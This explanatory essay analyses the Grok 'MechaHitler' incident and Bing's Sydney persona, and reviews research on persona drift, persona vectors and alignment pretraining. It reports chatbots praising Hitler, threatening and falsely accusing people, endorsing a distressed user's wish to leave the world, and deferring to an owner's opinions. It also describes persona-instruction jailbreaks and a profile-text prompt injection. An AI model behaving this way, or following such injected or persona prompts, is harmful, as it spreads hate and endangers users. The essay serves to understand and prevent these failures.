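Grok 4 soon supplied a fresh case. On 15 July xAI announced that it had found and mitigated "a couple of issues" with the new model, in a statement that Willison quotes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give and searched the internet. The search found the meme about MechaHitler. The July breakdown had thus contributed to another failure, a few days later and in a newer model:

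Grok's posts of 8 July 2025 led to news stories and jokes about "MechaHitler". When a user later asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web, which brought the meme into its context, and it answered "MechaHitler".

Bing Chat had also found articles about its own behaviour, but it mostly attacked the coverage, whereas Grok 4 accepted what it found. In both cases, the search engine returned text about the chatbot, and the model had to work out how that text related to the reply it was writing. Grok 4 could have given a better answer by writing that it had no surname, or that people had been calling it MechaHitler because of an earlier incident. It got the word from the search, but the model and its instructions led it to treat a joke as a fact about itself.

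xAI's repair was a longer prompt. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text warned that outside sources "cannot be trusted". It told Grok to represent "the identity you already know" and to avoid searching. The company later added "even when asked", presumably because users had found that they could simply ask it to search. This was a reasonable quick repair, and much like Microsoft's ban on questions about Bing itself. It left Grok 4 just as credulous about jokes on other subjects.

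#### Searching for Musk's opinions

The other issue in xAI's statement was how Grok 4 responded when a user asked "What do you think?" It reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to agree with them.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how users and journalists had discovered that Grok 4 did this. Willison asked it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the log of its reasoning showed a search of X restricted to Musk's posts. Other people saw it look for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but it did not look for them when asked about the best type of mango. If the user asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok 4 itself supported, it gave a longer answer and drew on a range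 of sources.

The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's opinions. It instructed Grok 4 to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that the model had information about who owned xAI and used the owner's opinions as the closest substitute for its own. Somebody could have hidden an instruction to consult Musk, and the restored lines of 8 July prove that unpublished instructions were possible at xAI. But the model's reasoning, which users could read, shows that it came up with consulting Musk by itself, so Willison's guess is more likely.

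xAI seems to have agreed. On 13 July the company added a comment to the prompt, describing the behaviour as undesirable for a truth-seeking AI and promising that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, it also told Grok that its answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

The comment came a day after xAI had called the cause of the July breakdown independent of the model. The two statements are consistent, since they concern different faults and probably different models. But the comment shows that xAI recognised that training could give a model an unwanted habit and that a prompt might not be enough to correct it. The company did not discuss whether this was also true of the antisemitism in its account of 8 July.

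### Abuse copied from user profiles in 2026

More than a year later, people were still getting @grok to post text that users had written. In August 2026, IBTimes UK reported that users had made it post false accusations and violent remarks about Musk by having it repeat text from their profiles. A follow-up, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), reported that Grok blamed a prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions or other material in text that a model will read. That description seems apt, but the chatbot generated it, as it did its statements about itself in 2025, and it is not an authority on what went wrong.

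The episode adds little to what is known about why Grok praised Hitler, because repeating a sentence on request does not show that a chatbot is inclined to write such things. It is stronger evidence of a failure in the safeguards around the model. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and a filter on outgoing posts should be able to catch a call for violence against a named person regardless of who wrote it first.

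### What experts blamed

Outside experts emphasized pretraining, fine-tuning or the prompt in their explanations. Most wrote without access to the model, and several wrote before xAI published the restored instructions.

Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X*, attribute Grok's antisemitic language mainly to pretraining. They argue that the model reproduced tropes from its training data that were already circulating online, including on X. Training data surely played a part, since a model that had never seen the "every damn time" meme could hardly have used it so fluently. But every large model is trained on a good deal of antisemitic writing, and Grok had been trained on it long before July. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, accepted that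 looser moderation on X could make Grok's data more hateful over time, but found it hard to be sure without knowing what the data contained. The reporter added that a gradual shift in the data would not explain a sudden change after a single update.

Messing thought that a change in training was a likelier cause than a system prompt. He argued that a developer who wanted to prevent hateful replies would do so during fine-tuning, or at least run a program to detect hate speech. Relying on one line of a prompt would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He also thought Musk's remark about manipulation was partly true but did not explain all of the pro-Nazi replies. Messing considered only the published line about political incorrectness, because nobody outside xAI then knew about the other eleven. His argument is still relevant to those lines, because they don't mention Nazis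 either. He was probably too quick to dismiss the prompt, though, because a safeguard's poor quality, while a reason to blame the developer, is not evidence that it stayed in place.

*Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* (Morrow and Eadicicco) also traces the posts to xAI's decisions about training. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the company was trying to train Grok away from what Musk saw as political correctness. *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* (Snoswell) cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI had told its AI Tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Musk had also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", though Snoswell adds that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies.

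Snoswell examined pretraining, fine-tuning, the prompt and the filters without settling on a single cause, but judged that the two published prompt lines about biased media and political incorrectness were "likely key factors". Alex Mahadevan's view was closest to xAI's. He told PolitiFact that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect", you get a flood of politically incorrect posts.

Andreas Schou, an AI researcher whom Cooper (2025) interviewed, suggested that a model's training links antisocial behaviours together, so a developer who trains it to be "anti-woke" also strengthens cruelty, dishonesty and Nazism. Cooper supports this with an experiment in which a model began to praise Hitler after researchers trained it to write insecure computer code. Schou also suggested that fine-tuning works like a series of gates, which stop the model from giving a bad answer after it has done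 most of the computation that leads to it.

The gate metaphor is helpful because an instruction in the prompt might open a gate without any new training. But the *New York Times* results count against the strong version of Schou's claim. In that test, prompts from the same weeks moved Grok's answers to the right and produced ordinary conservative positions, so Grok can evidently be steered to the right without reaching Nazism. Mowshowitz made a similar point about training, saying that skill could avoid such an outcome.

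Mowshowitz presumed that fine-tuning had caused most of the problem and that the prompt had contributed. He was confident that the published line would not have produced anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, on why a developer might be tempted to take a short cut. Roon argued that changing a model's politics properly takes thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions, and that using a prompt is much easier but leaves the model "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

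Read proposed a different explanation, that Grok was trying to be like Musk and had no sense of where to stop. Grok 4's searches make the first half of this plausible for Grok 4. Nobody has shown that the model behind the July posts did the same, and even if it did, imitating Musk is very different from recommending Hitler.

The experts disagree less than they seem to. The change to the prompt is by far the best explanation of the timing, and pretraining explains where the words came from. The role of fine-tuning is the hardest to assess. It should have made those words very unlikely even under a bad prompt, so xAI had either done too little of it or done some that made such words more likely. The available evidence doesn't show which, because xAI had published neither its training data nor a system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

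### Why permission to offend led to Hitler

xAI named three instructions and described their effects, but permission to offend people who are politically correct is not permission to praise Hitler. There are many other ways to offend them. Grok found some of these as well. PC Gamer reports that Turkey banned it after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and that Poland complained to the European Commission about its remarks on Polish politicians. Those insults look like what one would expect from a chatbot with orders to be blunt. The antisemitism needs a further explanation.

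Some of Grok's behavior has a fairly ordinary explanation. The name MechaHitler appears to have come up when a user made Grok choose between that and "Gigajew". Mowshowitz thought it was only a bit of a stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. He thought no other model would have fallen for the trick, and pointed out that Grok could have picked the other name. He also noticed that Grok rejected "genocidal" solutions when a Jewish user asked, which suggests that it was too eager to please and changed its view of genocide to suit its audience.

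Hitler's prominence may also matter. According to NPR, Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, praised him within 24 hours of its release. Hitler is one of the first names people use online when they want to shock others or bait a machine into doing so, and a model that predicts text will learn this.

A rough calculation shows how these influences could combine. Suppose that a model, in effect, has to guess what kind of writer would produce the next reply. To keep it simple, there are two candidates, a blunt but decent commentator and a neo-Nazi. The model starts with some odds between them, and everything in its context shifts the odds:

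odds after reading the context = starting odds × effect of the instructions × effect of the thread

Suppose the odds of a neo-Nazi reply start at 1 to 1,000, an instruction to offend the politically correct multiplies them by 10, and a gleeful neo-Nazi thread multiplies them by 50. The instruction raises the odds because extremists describe themselves as offending the politically correct more often than other people do. The chance of a neo-Nazi reply is then about 1% with the instruction alone, about 5% with the thread alone, and 33% (odds of 1 to 2) with both.

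These numbers are invented, and a real model chooses among far more than two kinds of writer. But they illustrate how harmless-looking lines could do great damage in a bad thread and very little in a survey of political opinions. The same reasoning may explain the Steinberg reply. For Grok to answer with antisemitism, the troll's post only had to resemble posts that attract antisemitic replies, even if it wasn't antisemitic itself. Somebody seems to have created the account to provoke such replies.

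All three numbers depend on the weights. If fine-tuning had lowered the starting odds to 1 in 100,000, the same instruction in the same thread would have produced a neo-Nazi reply about 0.5% of the time. That would still be a serious fault in a public chatbot, but a far smaller one. xAI could therefore test its claim of independence by running the threads of 8 July, with the restored lines, through earlier and later versions of Grok. If all the versions praised Hitler about equally often, the prompt would be mostly to blame, but if only the July version did, something had gone wrong in its training.

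xAI has not reported such a test. Its account identifies the line that gave Grok permission to offend, but it doesn't explain why, out of everything in the model that the permission could have released, Grok so readily produced praise of Hitler.

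## Experiments on how conversations and instructions change a model's persona

Only xAI can run the threads of 8 July 2025 through old versions of Grok, and outsiders can no longer use the model behind the original Bing Chat. Researchers have instead studied long conversations, tone mirroring and persona instructions in other models. These studies can still help readers judge how plausible the two companies' explanations are.

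### Finding the assistant persona inside a model

People judged Bing's and Grok's personas from the chatbots' replies. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's replies and its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. Unlike the weights, activations change with the context. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, and the difference between two lists as a direction.

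Lu and colleagues used three models whose weights are public: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. Another model checked whether the replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of those that were. They did the same for replies the model gave as its ordinary self, the helpful assistant. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, *v*, which they called the Assistant Axis:

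v = average for the ordinary assistant − average for all the characters

To find where a new reply lies along this axis, they averaged its activations, *h*, and projected the result onto *v*:

position = (h · v) / |v|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the length of *v*. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the assistant's average is (5, 4) and the characters' average is (1, 1), then *v* is (4, 3), whose length is 5. The assistant's position is 6.4 and the average character's is 1.4. A reply with activations of (2, 3) has a position of 3.4, so it lies two fifths of the way from the average character to the assistant.

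Such a calculation always produces a direction, whether or not the direction means anything. Lu and colleagues had two good reasons to think this one was meaningful. They found nearly the same direction when they searched for the largest difference among the characters without specifying which end was the assistant. The characters at each end were also alike, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

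Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, even when a prompt told it to be a debugger. When the researchers directly pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the direction, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The direction therefore influences the persona rather than merely correlating with it.

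Models that had only been pretrained already had a similar axis. Pushing them towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more like therapists and consultants. Lu and colleagues concluded that later training steers a model towards one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### Subject matter as well as length

Lu and colleagues then had each model hold 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems that people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns, about the length at which Microsoft said Bing's problems began. Three other AI models took turns playing the user. The models being tested had no system prompt.

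All three models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened whichever model played the user, and without anyone deliberately trying to make the models break their rules. Conversation length alone does not seem to explain the drift, because the coding conversations drifted much less.

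Roose's conversation was long, and it touched on one of the riskiest subjects, the model itself. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings, or to describe what its existence felt like, were among those that moved models furthest from the assistant persona. Roose did this when he asked about Bing's stress and its shadow self. Von Hagen also asked Bing about itself, which may help explain why it threatened him without a long conversation first.

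An analysis of 15,000 user messages supports the same conclusion. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. This is evidence against the idea that the persona wears down a little with every turn.

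A conversation's length can still matter indirectly, because the latest message depends on what came before it. Roose, for example, worked up to his request about the shadow self.

Practical requests had the opposite effect. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading. It gave unethical advice at first, but moved back towards the assistant persona as the user asked for ordinary explanations. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. Roose's question about a rake had no lasting effect on Bing, perhaps because one practical request was not enough after so much emotional talk.

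In another conversation, closer to Roose's, a simulated user told Llama about their growing attachment to it. Llama was cautious at first, but later claimed it had never interacted with anyone like the user, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages while holding Llama near the assistant end, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

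They did this by setting a floor, *τ*, for the model's position. Whenever a reply fell below the floor, the software added just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back up to *τ*. With a floor of 5 in the earlier example, the software would raise the reply at 3.4 by 1.6. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's rules, without reducing scores on four tests of ability. Drift away from the assistant was therefore probably part of the cause of those answers.

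A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though the two personas were about equally far from the assistant, so distance from the assistant isn't the same as malice. The position of a reply correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

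#### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that coding does not always keep a model's persona stable. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. For their main comparison, they took one session of 9,643 steps and gave 23 models the text leading up to 12 points in it. They then asked each model something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length.

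A model might reply that it had no preferences when asked after the filler, but choose Python and explain why when asked after the real session. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely answers matched the usual assistant manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The filler was as long as the session, so length can't explain the difference. The shift was present at the first point measured in each session and did not build up afterwards.

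This change is very mild compared with Bing's, and its measured size depends on which model judges it. When Ding and colleagues had five families of AI models score answers from the wider collection, the judges disagreed even about whether the average shift was up or down. The differences between the tested models were more consistent. In an extension from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all after the same conversation.

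### When long chats restore the default

Some long conversations make a model better behaved. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used an AI model to help write 100 sets of 100 user messages, which they gave to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every set once with no special persona, once with a system prompt that told it to be sarcastic and annoying, and once with a system prompt that told it to be cold and machine-like. An AI judge, calibrated against human ratings, scored the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

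The prompts worked well at first. Over the first 33 turns, the sarcastic persona raised the score for inappropriate communication by 3.4 points in DeepSeek, 3.5 in GPT-4o mini and 4.6 in Gemini. But over the full 100 turns, the score fell by about 3 points in DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, which brought them much closer to their usual manner. In Gemini it fell by only 0.15. The cold persona became warmer in all three models, with scores for empathic language rising by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

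The opposite happened to Bing, which grew less like an assistant as Roose talked to it. Microsoft's term "conversational drift" would cover changes in either direction.

The two results are easier to reconcile if long conversations mainly weaken the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that this was partly due to attention decay, in which the instructions count for less relative to the rest of the context as a conversation grows. For example, if a system prompt has 1,000 tokens and each turn adds 250, the prompt makes up half of the context after four turns, 21% after 15 and 7% after 50. These shares don't measure the prompt's influence, because models don't spread their attention evenly over a text, but they show how quickly other text can outweigh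 it.

When instructions lose influence, the persona that emerges depends on the model and the conversation. The models that Reani and colleagues tested had been extensively fine-tuned, so they could fall back on a polite assistant persona. Microsoft probably launched Bing Chat with much less of this training, in which case its politeness depended more on the metaprompt. As the metaprompt lost influence, Roose's questions and Bing's own emotional replies would have shaped its behavior more.

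Reani and colleagues also fixed the users' messages in advance, so a user who had just been insulted carried on asking for advice. This made the comparison between models fair, but it couldn't reproduce a quarrel like Bing's argument with a user about what year it was. Bing's stubbornness annoyed that user, whose annoyed replies became part of Bing's context and affected how it behaved. The experiment's software also dropped older messages from long conversations, which might by itself have changed the model's manner.

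The conversations in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) all fitted within the models' limits, so that last problem doesn't affect them. The researchers gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. The characters gradually faded, and the models' answers came to resemble those they gave with no persona. The models also refused more harmful requests as this happened.

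The models fell out of character faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when users interviewed the character about its life. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests keep a model in its assistant persona. It may also help explain why most people who used Bing for searches never saw the Sydney persona.

### How readily models copy a partner

Microsoft said Bing reflected the user's tone, and xAI blamed an instruction that told Grok to do the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) measured a related effect by having seven models debate one another and copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics. Each debate lasted 20 turns.

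Copies of the same model gradually settled into a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's style, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners into its own habit of commenting on the conversation, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. So how much a chatbot mirrors tone depends partly on its model, and one chatbot might match the anger in a message much more than another would.

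The debates between copies are also relevant to Bing's declarations of love, which resembled its own earlier messages more than Roose's. A model can strengthen its own style by responding to it. Ko and Geiping mention an extreme case reported by Anthropic, in which over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. For illustration, a style that grew 10% stronger with every reply would be more than four times as strong after 16 replies. A human partner can try to interrupt this process, but Roose tried and failed.

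### What a persona instruction can do

xAI's explanation requires a few lines of text to change a model's behaviour drastically while its weights stay the same. Lu and colleagues' results make this quite believable. They took 1,100 pairs of persona instructions and harmful questions from an existing collection of attacks. Without the instructions, their three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions. With them, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%.

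But these instructions were much more extreme than xAI's. One told the model to be an eco-extremist who promoted violence, whereas xAI's restored lines asked for a blunt, engaging reply that matched the tone of the thread. The results show that instructions can have very large effects, but not that xAI's lines would have had a very large effect in another model.

In a test closer to this question, Reani and colleagues gave their three models the same instruction to be unethical and psychologically harmful, followed by a single message about mental health. They repeated this 100 times for each model. DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt. GPT-4o mini either refused or gave a safe answer every time. Gemini complied every time.

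The instruction was identical, so the difference must have come from the models or from the software around them. The test used only one message, and DeepSeek's result reflects a block in the service, so it may not be evidence of anything about the model's weights. Still, the test shows that an instruction that makes one chatbot abusive on every attempt can fail completely with another.

### Separating prompting from training

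Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced the method that Lu and colleagues adapted. It finds a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. The researchers begin with a description of the trait in ordinary language. An AI model uses this to write pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both, and a judge scores how strongly each reply shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets of average activations:

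v = average when showing the trait − average when suppressing it

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses for the resulting vector. Developers can project a model's activations onto it to monitor the trait, or add or subtract it to strengthen or weaken the trait. According to Lu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also showed that persona vectors can be used to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning.

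The same measurement can therefore help to separate the two kinds of cause at issue in Grok's case. In the earlier notation, a model's activations depend on its weights, *w*, and its context, *c*. Changing only one of them at a time gives two different shifts:

shift from the prompt = position with (old w, new c) − position with (old w, old c)

shift from training = position with (new w, old c) − position with (old w, old c)

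If xAI had a vector for hostility towards Jews, it could run the threads of 8 July through the July model with and without the restored instructions. A large difference in hostility along that vector would support xAI's account of the trigger. xAI could then compare the July model with a model from May on the same threads, both without the restored instructions. If the July model was much further along the hostile direction, training had moved it there before the code update. If both differences were large, the prompt and the training would both have contributed.

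Researchers using this method have to think of a trait before they can look for it, and a vector from one version of a model may work poorly on another. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have for Grok 3 or the original Bing Chat.

### The spread of Sydney through training data

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* reprints Gwern's February 2023 argument that Microsoft would not be able to get rid of Sydney by changing Bing. People had published many articles, posts and screenshots about Sydney, so a future model could find the character through a web search, as Grok 4 later did with the name MechaHitler. It could also learn the character in pretraining, where this writing would create "an easily-located 'Sydney' concept".

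In a 2024 follow-up, Gwern reported that people had found Sydney-like personas in several newer models. The most striking came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released without the usual fine-tuning. Gwern had expected this because the model was large enough to memorise a great deal, its training data was recent enough to include text about Sydney, and it had no assistant persona to hide the character. Gwern expected the character to be present in fine-tuned products too, but hard to bring out. That prediction is difficult to test, because a sceptic can always object that the user's prompt created the character.

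*selection pressures on lm personas* also describes Sydney as present in Llama models. It suggests that such characters might become more common because dramatic personas attract more attention than dull, polite ones, so people write more about them and later models train on more text about them.

In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) compiled texts for studying how instructions change a model's persona. They asked models to write long fairy tales for a child about pairs of animals, with hidden meanings such as the coexistence of humans and AI. Each model wrote with no system prompt, with the original Bing prompt, and with only "You are Sydney" as the prompt. Three prompt conditions, six themes and 21 pairs of animals give 378 texts per model, or 4,536 for the 12 models they report, although their list names 11.

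The three-word prompt doesn't describe Sydney's character, so anything distinctive about the result has to come from what the model learned in training. Under this prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a tale about a turtle and a hedgehog in strings of short, nearly parallel sentences, much as Bing had done in 2023. Milička and Bednářová think that Bing's repetition probably came from a badly chosen sampling method, the procedure for picking each word from the model's probabilities. Claude's sampling had no such problem, so Claude had presumably learned the repetition as part of the character.

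Their explanation also weakens Gwern's argument that the repetition pointed to a lack of RLHF, because a poor sampling method could have caused the repetition even in a well-trained model. Milička and Bednářová call the sampling method only a probable cause, and they suspect that imperfect fine-tuning and the long, strange system prompt also contributed to the original Sydney.

Not all the models accepted the role. Given the original Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused to write 59 of its 126 tales and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 3 Opus played Sydney freely when given only the three words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, given the Bing prompt, said that it was Claude but still wrote the tale. The old prompt evidently did not bring back the old behaviour by itself, which is some evidence that creating Sydney also required the right model.

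The collection is mainly a resource for other researchers. It shows that some of Sydney's style has survived, but not that its hostility has. Milička and Bednářová did not measure hostility, and a children's story about a hedgehog gives a model little reason to make threats. They included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older than most of the writing about Sydney. Comparing these with the newer models could reveal how much of the character comes from that writing, but they leave this analysis to others.

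#### Whether reading about bad AI makes a model bad

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the broader idea behind Gwern's prediction. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then asked every model to choose between a good and a bad action by an AI, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

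The researchers had written the extra documents around some of the questions and held the rest back. These are the percentages of bad choices before fine-tuning:

| What the model read | Questions covered by the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

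Models trained without discussion of AI made better choices, which supports the idea that such writing influences them. But adding stories about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on the held-out questions. After fine-tuning, the model trained on those stories even made fewer bad choices than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to identify and discourage in later training. Stories about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, most of which remained after fine-tuning.

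A model can therefore learn to imitate Sydney without becoming more likely to behave like Sydney unprompted. But the models tested were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the invented documents did not build up one famous character the way the coverage of Sydney did.

Text about Sydney in training data can't explain the original Bing Chat's behavior, because people wrote almost all of it after the launch. xAI trained Grok later, so Grok's training data probably included text about Sydney, Tay and other chatbots that had gone wrong. That may have made a rebellious chatbot a more familiar character for Grok to play. But Grok's posts of 8 July resembled what neo-Nazis write on X much more than they resembled Sydney's messages.

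## What each explanation implies about the model's dispositions

Both companies explained a breakdown by pointing to the text their model had received, and one formula covers both cases. Let P(c) be the share of its replies that a chatbot writes in context *c*, and P(bad | c, w) the chance that a model with weights *w* writes something bad in that context. Multiplying the two for every context and adding up the results gives the overall rate of bad replies:

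rate of bad replies = Σ_c P(c) × P(bad | c, w)

Users and the developer's software and instructions together determine P(c), the probability that the model receives context c. The model's disposition is P(bad | c, w), the probability that it produces bad output in that context given its weights w. A company can reduce bad output by changing either factor. Microsoft's cap prevented long contexts, and xAI's repair removed the old instructions from the contexts Grok received. As the companies described them, neither step changed the weights.

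### What a cap on conversations changes

Imagine a chatbot that writes 100,000 replies a week and becomes more hostile as conversations go on. Its developer then limits conversations to five turns. Users who reach the limit start new conversations, so the number of replies stays the same. With invented rates, the result might be:

| Turn | Chance that a reply is hostile | Replies before the cap | Hostile replies before | Replies after the cap | Hostile replies after |
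|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.01% | 80,000 | 8 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 6 to 15 | 0.1% | 15,000 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 or later | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100,000 | 73 | 100,000 | 10 |

The cap is useful because it cuts hostile replies from 73 a week to 10, but it does not change the rates in the second column. If the developer later allowed 15 turns and changed nothing else, hostile replies would rise to about 24 a week. The 10 that remain under the cap come from short conversations, like the one in which Bing threatened von Hagen.

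The developer could also get from 73 to about ten by training a new model that was hostile one-seventh as often at every stage. The weekly totals would look the same, so a drop in complaints doesn't show which repair the developer made. But if somebody got round the cap, for instance by pasting a long quarrel into a first message, the old model would be much more likely than the new one to join in.

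Real conversations differ in topic as well as length. The 1% for late turns is an average, which might combine a rate near zero for people fixing code with a much higher one for people asking about the chatbot's secret desires. Such differences are likely, because in Lu and colleagues' experiments, conversations about therapy and philosophy moved models further from the assistant persona than coding did.

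### Two models under two prompts

In its ablations, xAI apparently varied the instructions and kept the model the same. To see what such a test leaves out, imagine running one set of angry threads through two models, each with and without the restored lines. These are invented numbers of abusive replies per 1,000:

| | Ordinary prompt | With the restored lines |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 80 |
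| Model B | 1 | 3 |

An engineer who has only model A sees abuse jump from 2 to 80 after restoring the lines, and correctly concludes that they caused the jump. Another engineer compares the two models with the lines restored, sees 80 for model A and 3 for the other, and also correctly concludes that the choice of model caused the difference.

Abuse rises by 79 from the best result in the table to the worst. Adding the restored lines to model B's prompt accounts for 2 of that increase, and switching from model B to model A under the ordinary prompt accounts for 1. The remaining 76 appear only when model A receives the restored lines, so there is no sensible way to divide them between the prompt and the model.

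Suppose model B had scored 75 with the restored lines instead of 3. Model A's results would be the same, but xAI would have a strong case that almost any model would have failed. The first engineer could not distinguish this situation from the one in the table, no matter how many ablations they ran on model A.

Nobody has published the second row for Grok. Mowshowitz's confidence in other companies' models concerned only the public line about political incorrectness. Reani and colleagues gave three chatbots the same abusive instruction and found that real models can differ as much as A and B do.

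An ablation on a fixed set of threads would also not measure how P(c) changed during the day. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary video from a careers-advice nonprofit, describes how screenshots of Grok's worst replies attracted more people who wanted to provoke it.

### What each company committed itself to

| | Microsoft, February 2023 | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Long conversations and the user's tone | A code update that added old instructions |
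| The model's part | It could become confused and sometimes copied the user's tone | None, since the cause was "independent" of the model |
| Behaviour described | Repetitive or unhelpful replies and an unintended style | Ignoring "core values" to be engaging, and following earlier posts instead of refusing |
| First repair | A cap on turns | Removal of the instructions and the old code |

Microsoft wrote that the model at times reflected the user's tone. This is a claim about P(bad | c, w), namely that this model tends to be rude when the user is rude. In its post about the cap, Microsoft added that very long sessions could confuse "the underlying chat model". It therefore attributed part of the problem to the underlying model, which xAI later ruled out as a cause in Grok's case.

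However, Microsoft admitted only that its model might copy a rude user, not that it might threaten a civil one. According to *AI #1*, Narayanan told the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to suggest that Bing's failures were just a matter of tone. The agency's own conversation with Bing supports his criticism, since Bing falsely claimed to have evidence linking a reporter to a murder, which would be harmful in any tone.

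xAI called the code update "the root cause", in the part of its statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. It then described what the restored lines did. They steered "the @grok functionality to ignore its core values in certain circumstances", as Engadget quotes it, to make the reply engaging. "Functionality" may be a careful choice of word, because it covers the surrounding software as well as the model. But that software mostly collects posts and joins pieces of text together. Only when the model writes a reply does it favour a value or a joke that will please the thread.

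xAI did not explain where these core values were. If they were in Grok's ordinary prompt, the model received conflicting instructions, and its weights determined which ones prevailed. If xAI had trained them into the weights, a few lines of text were enough to override that training. On either reading, xAI described a model that tended to put engagement first when its instructions asked for engagement. That is a disposition, although xAI never called it one.

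### The defence that Grok followed its instructions

The best defence of xAI is that a model which follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. Developers want models to follow instructions well because a novelist may need a convincing villain and a business may want a blunt assistant. If a developer tells such a model to reflect the tone of a post, and the post is by a neo-Nazi, then a hateful reply shows that the model followed its instructions, and the person who should have removed the instruction is at fault.

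Some of Grok's behaviour fits this defence well. 80,000 Hours found that Polish users were among the first to notice the change. The day before, Grok had answered their political questions neutrally and not responded in kind to provocative language. On 8 July, it answered a post about a politician named Giertych with "Exactly", followed by an obscene suggestion about what to do to him, which is consistent with the instructions in the restored lines.

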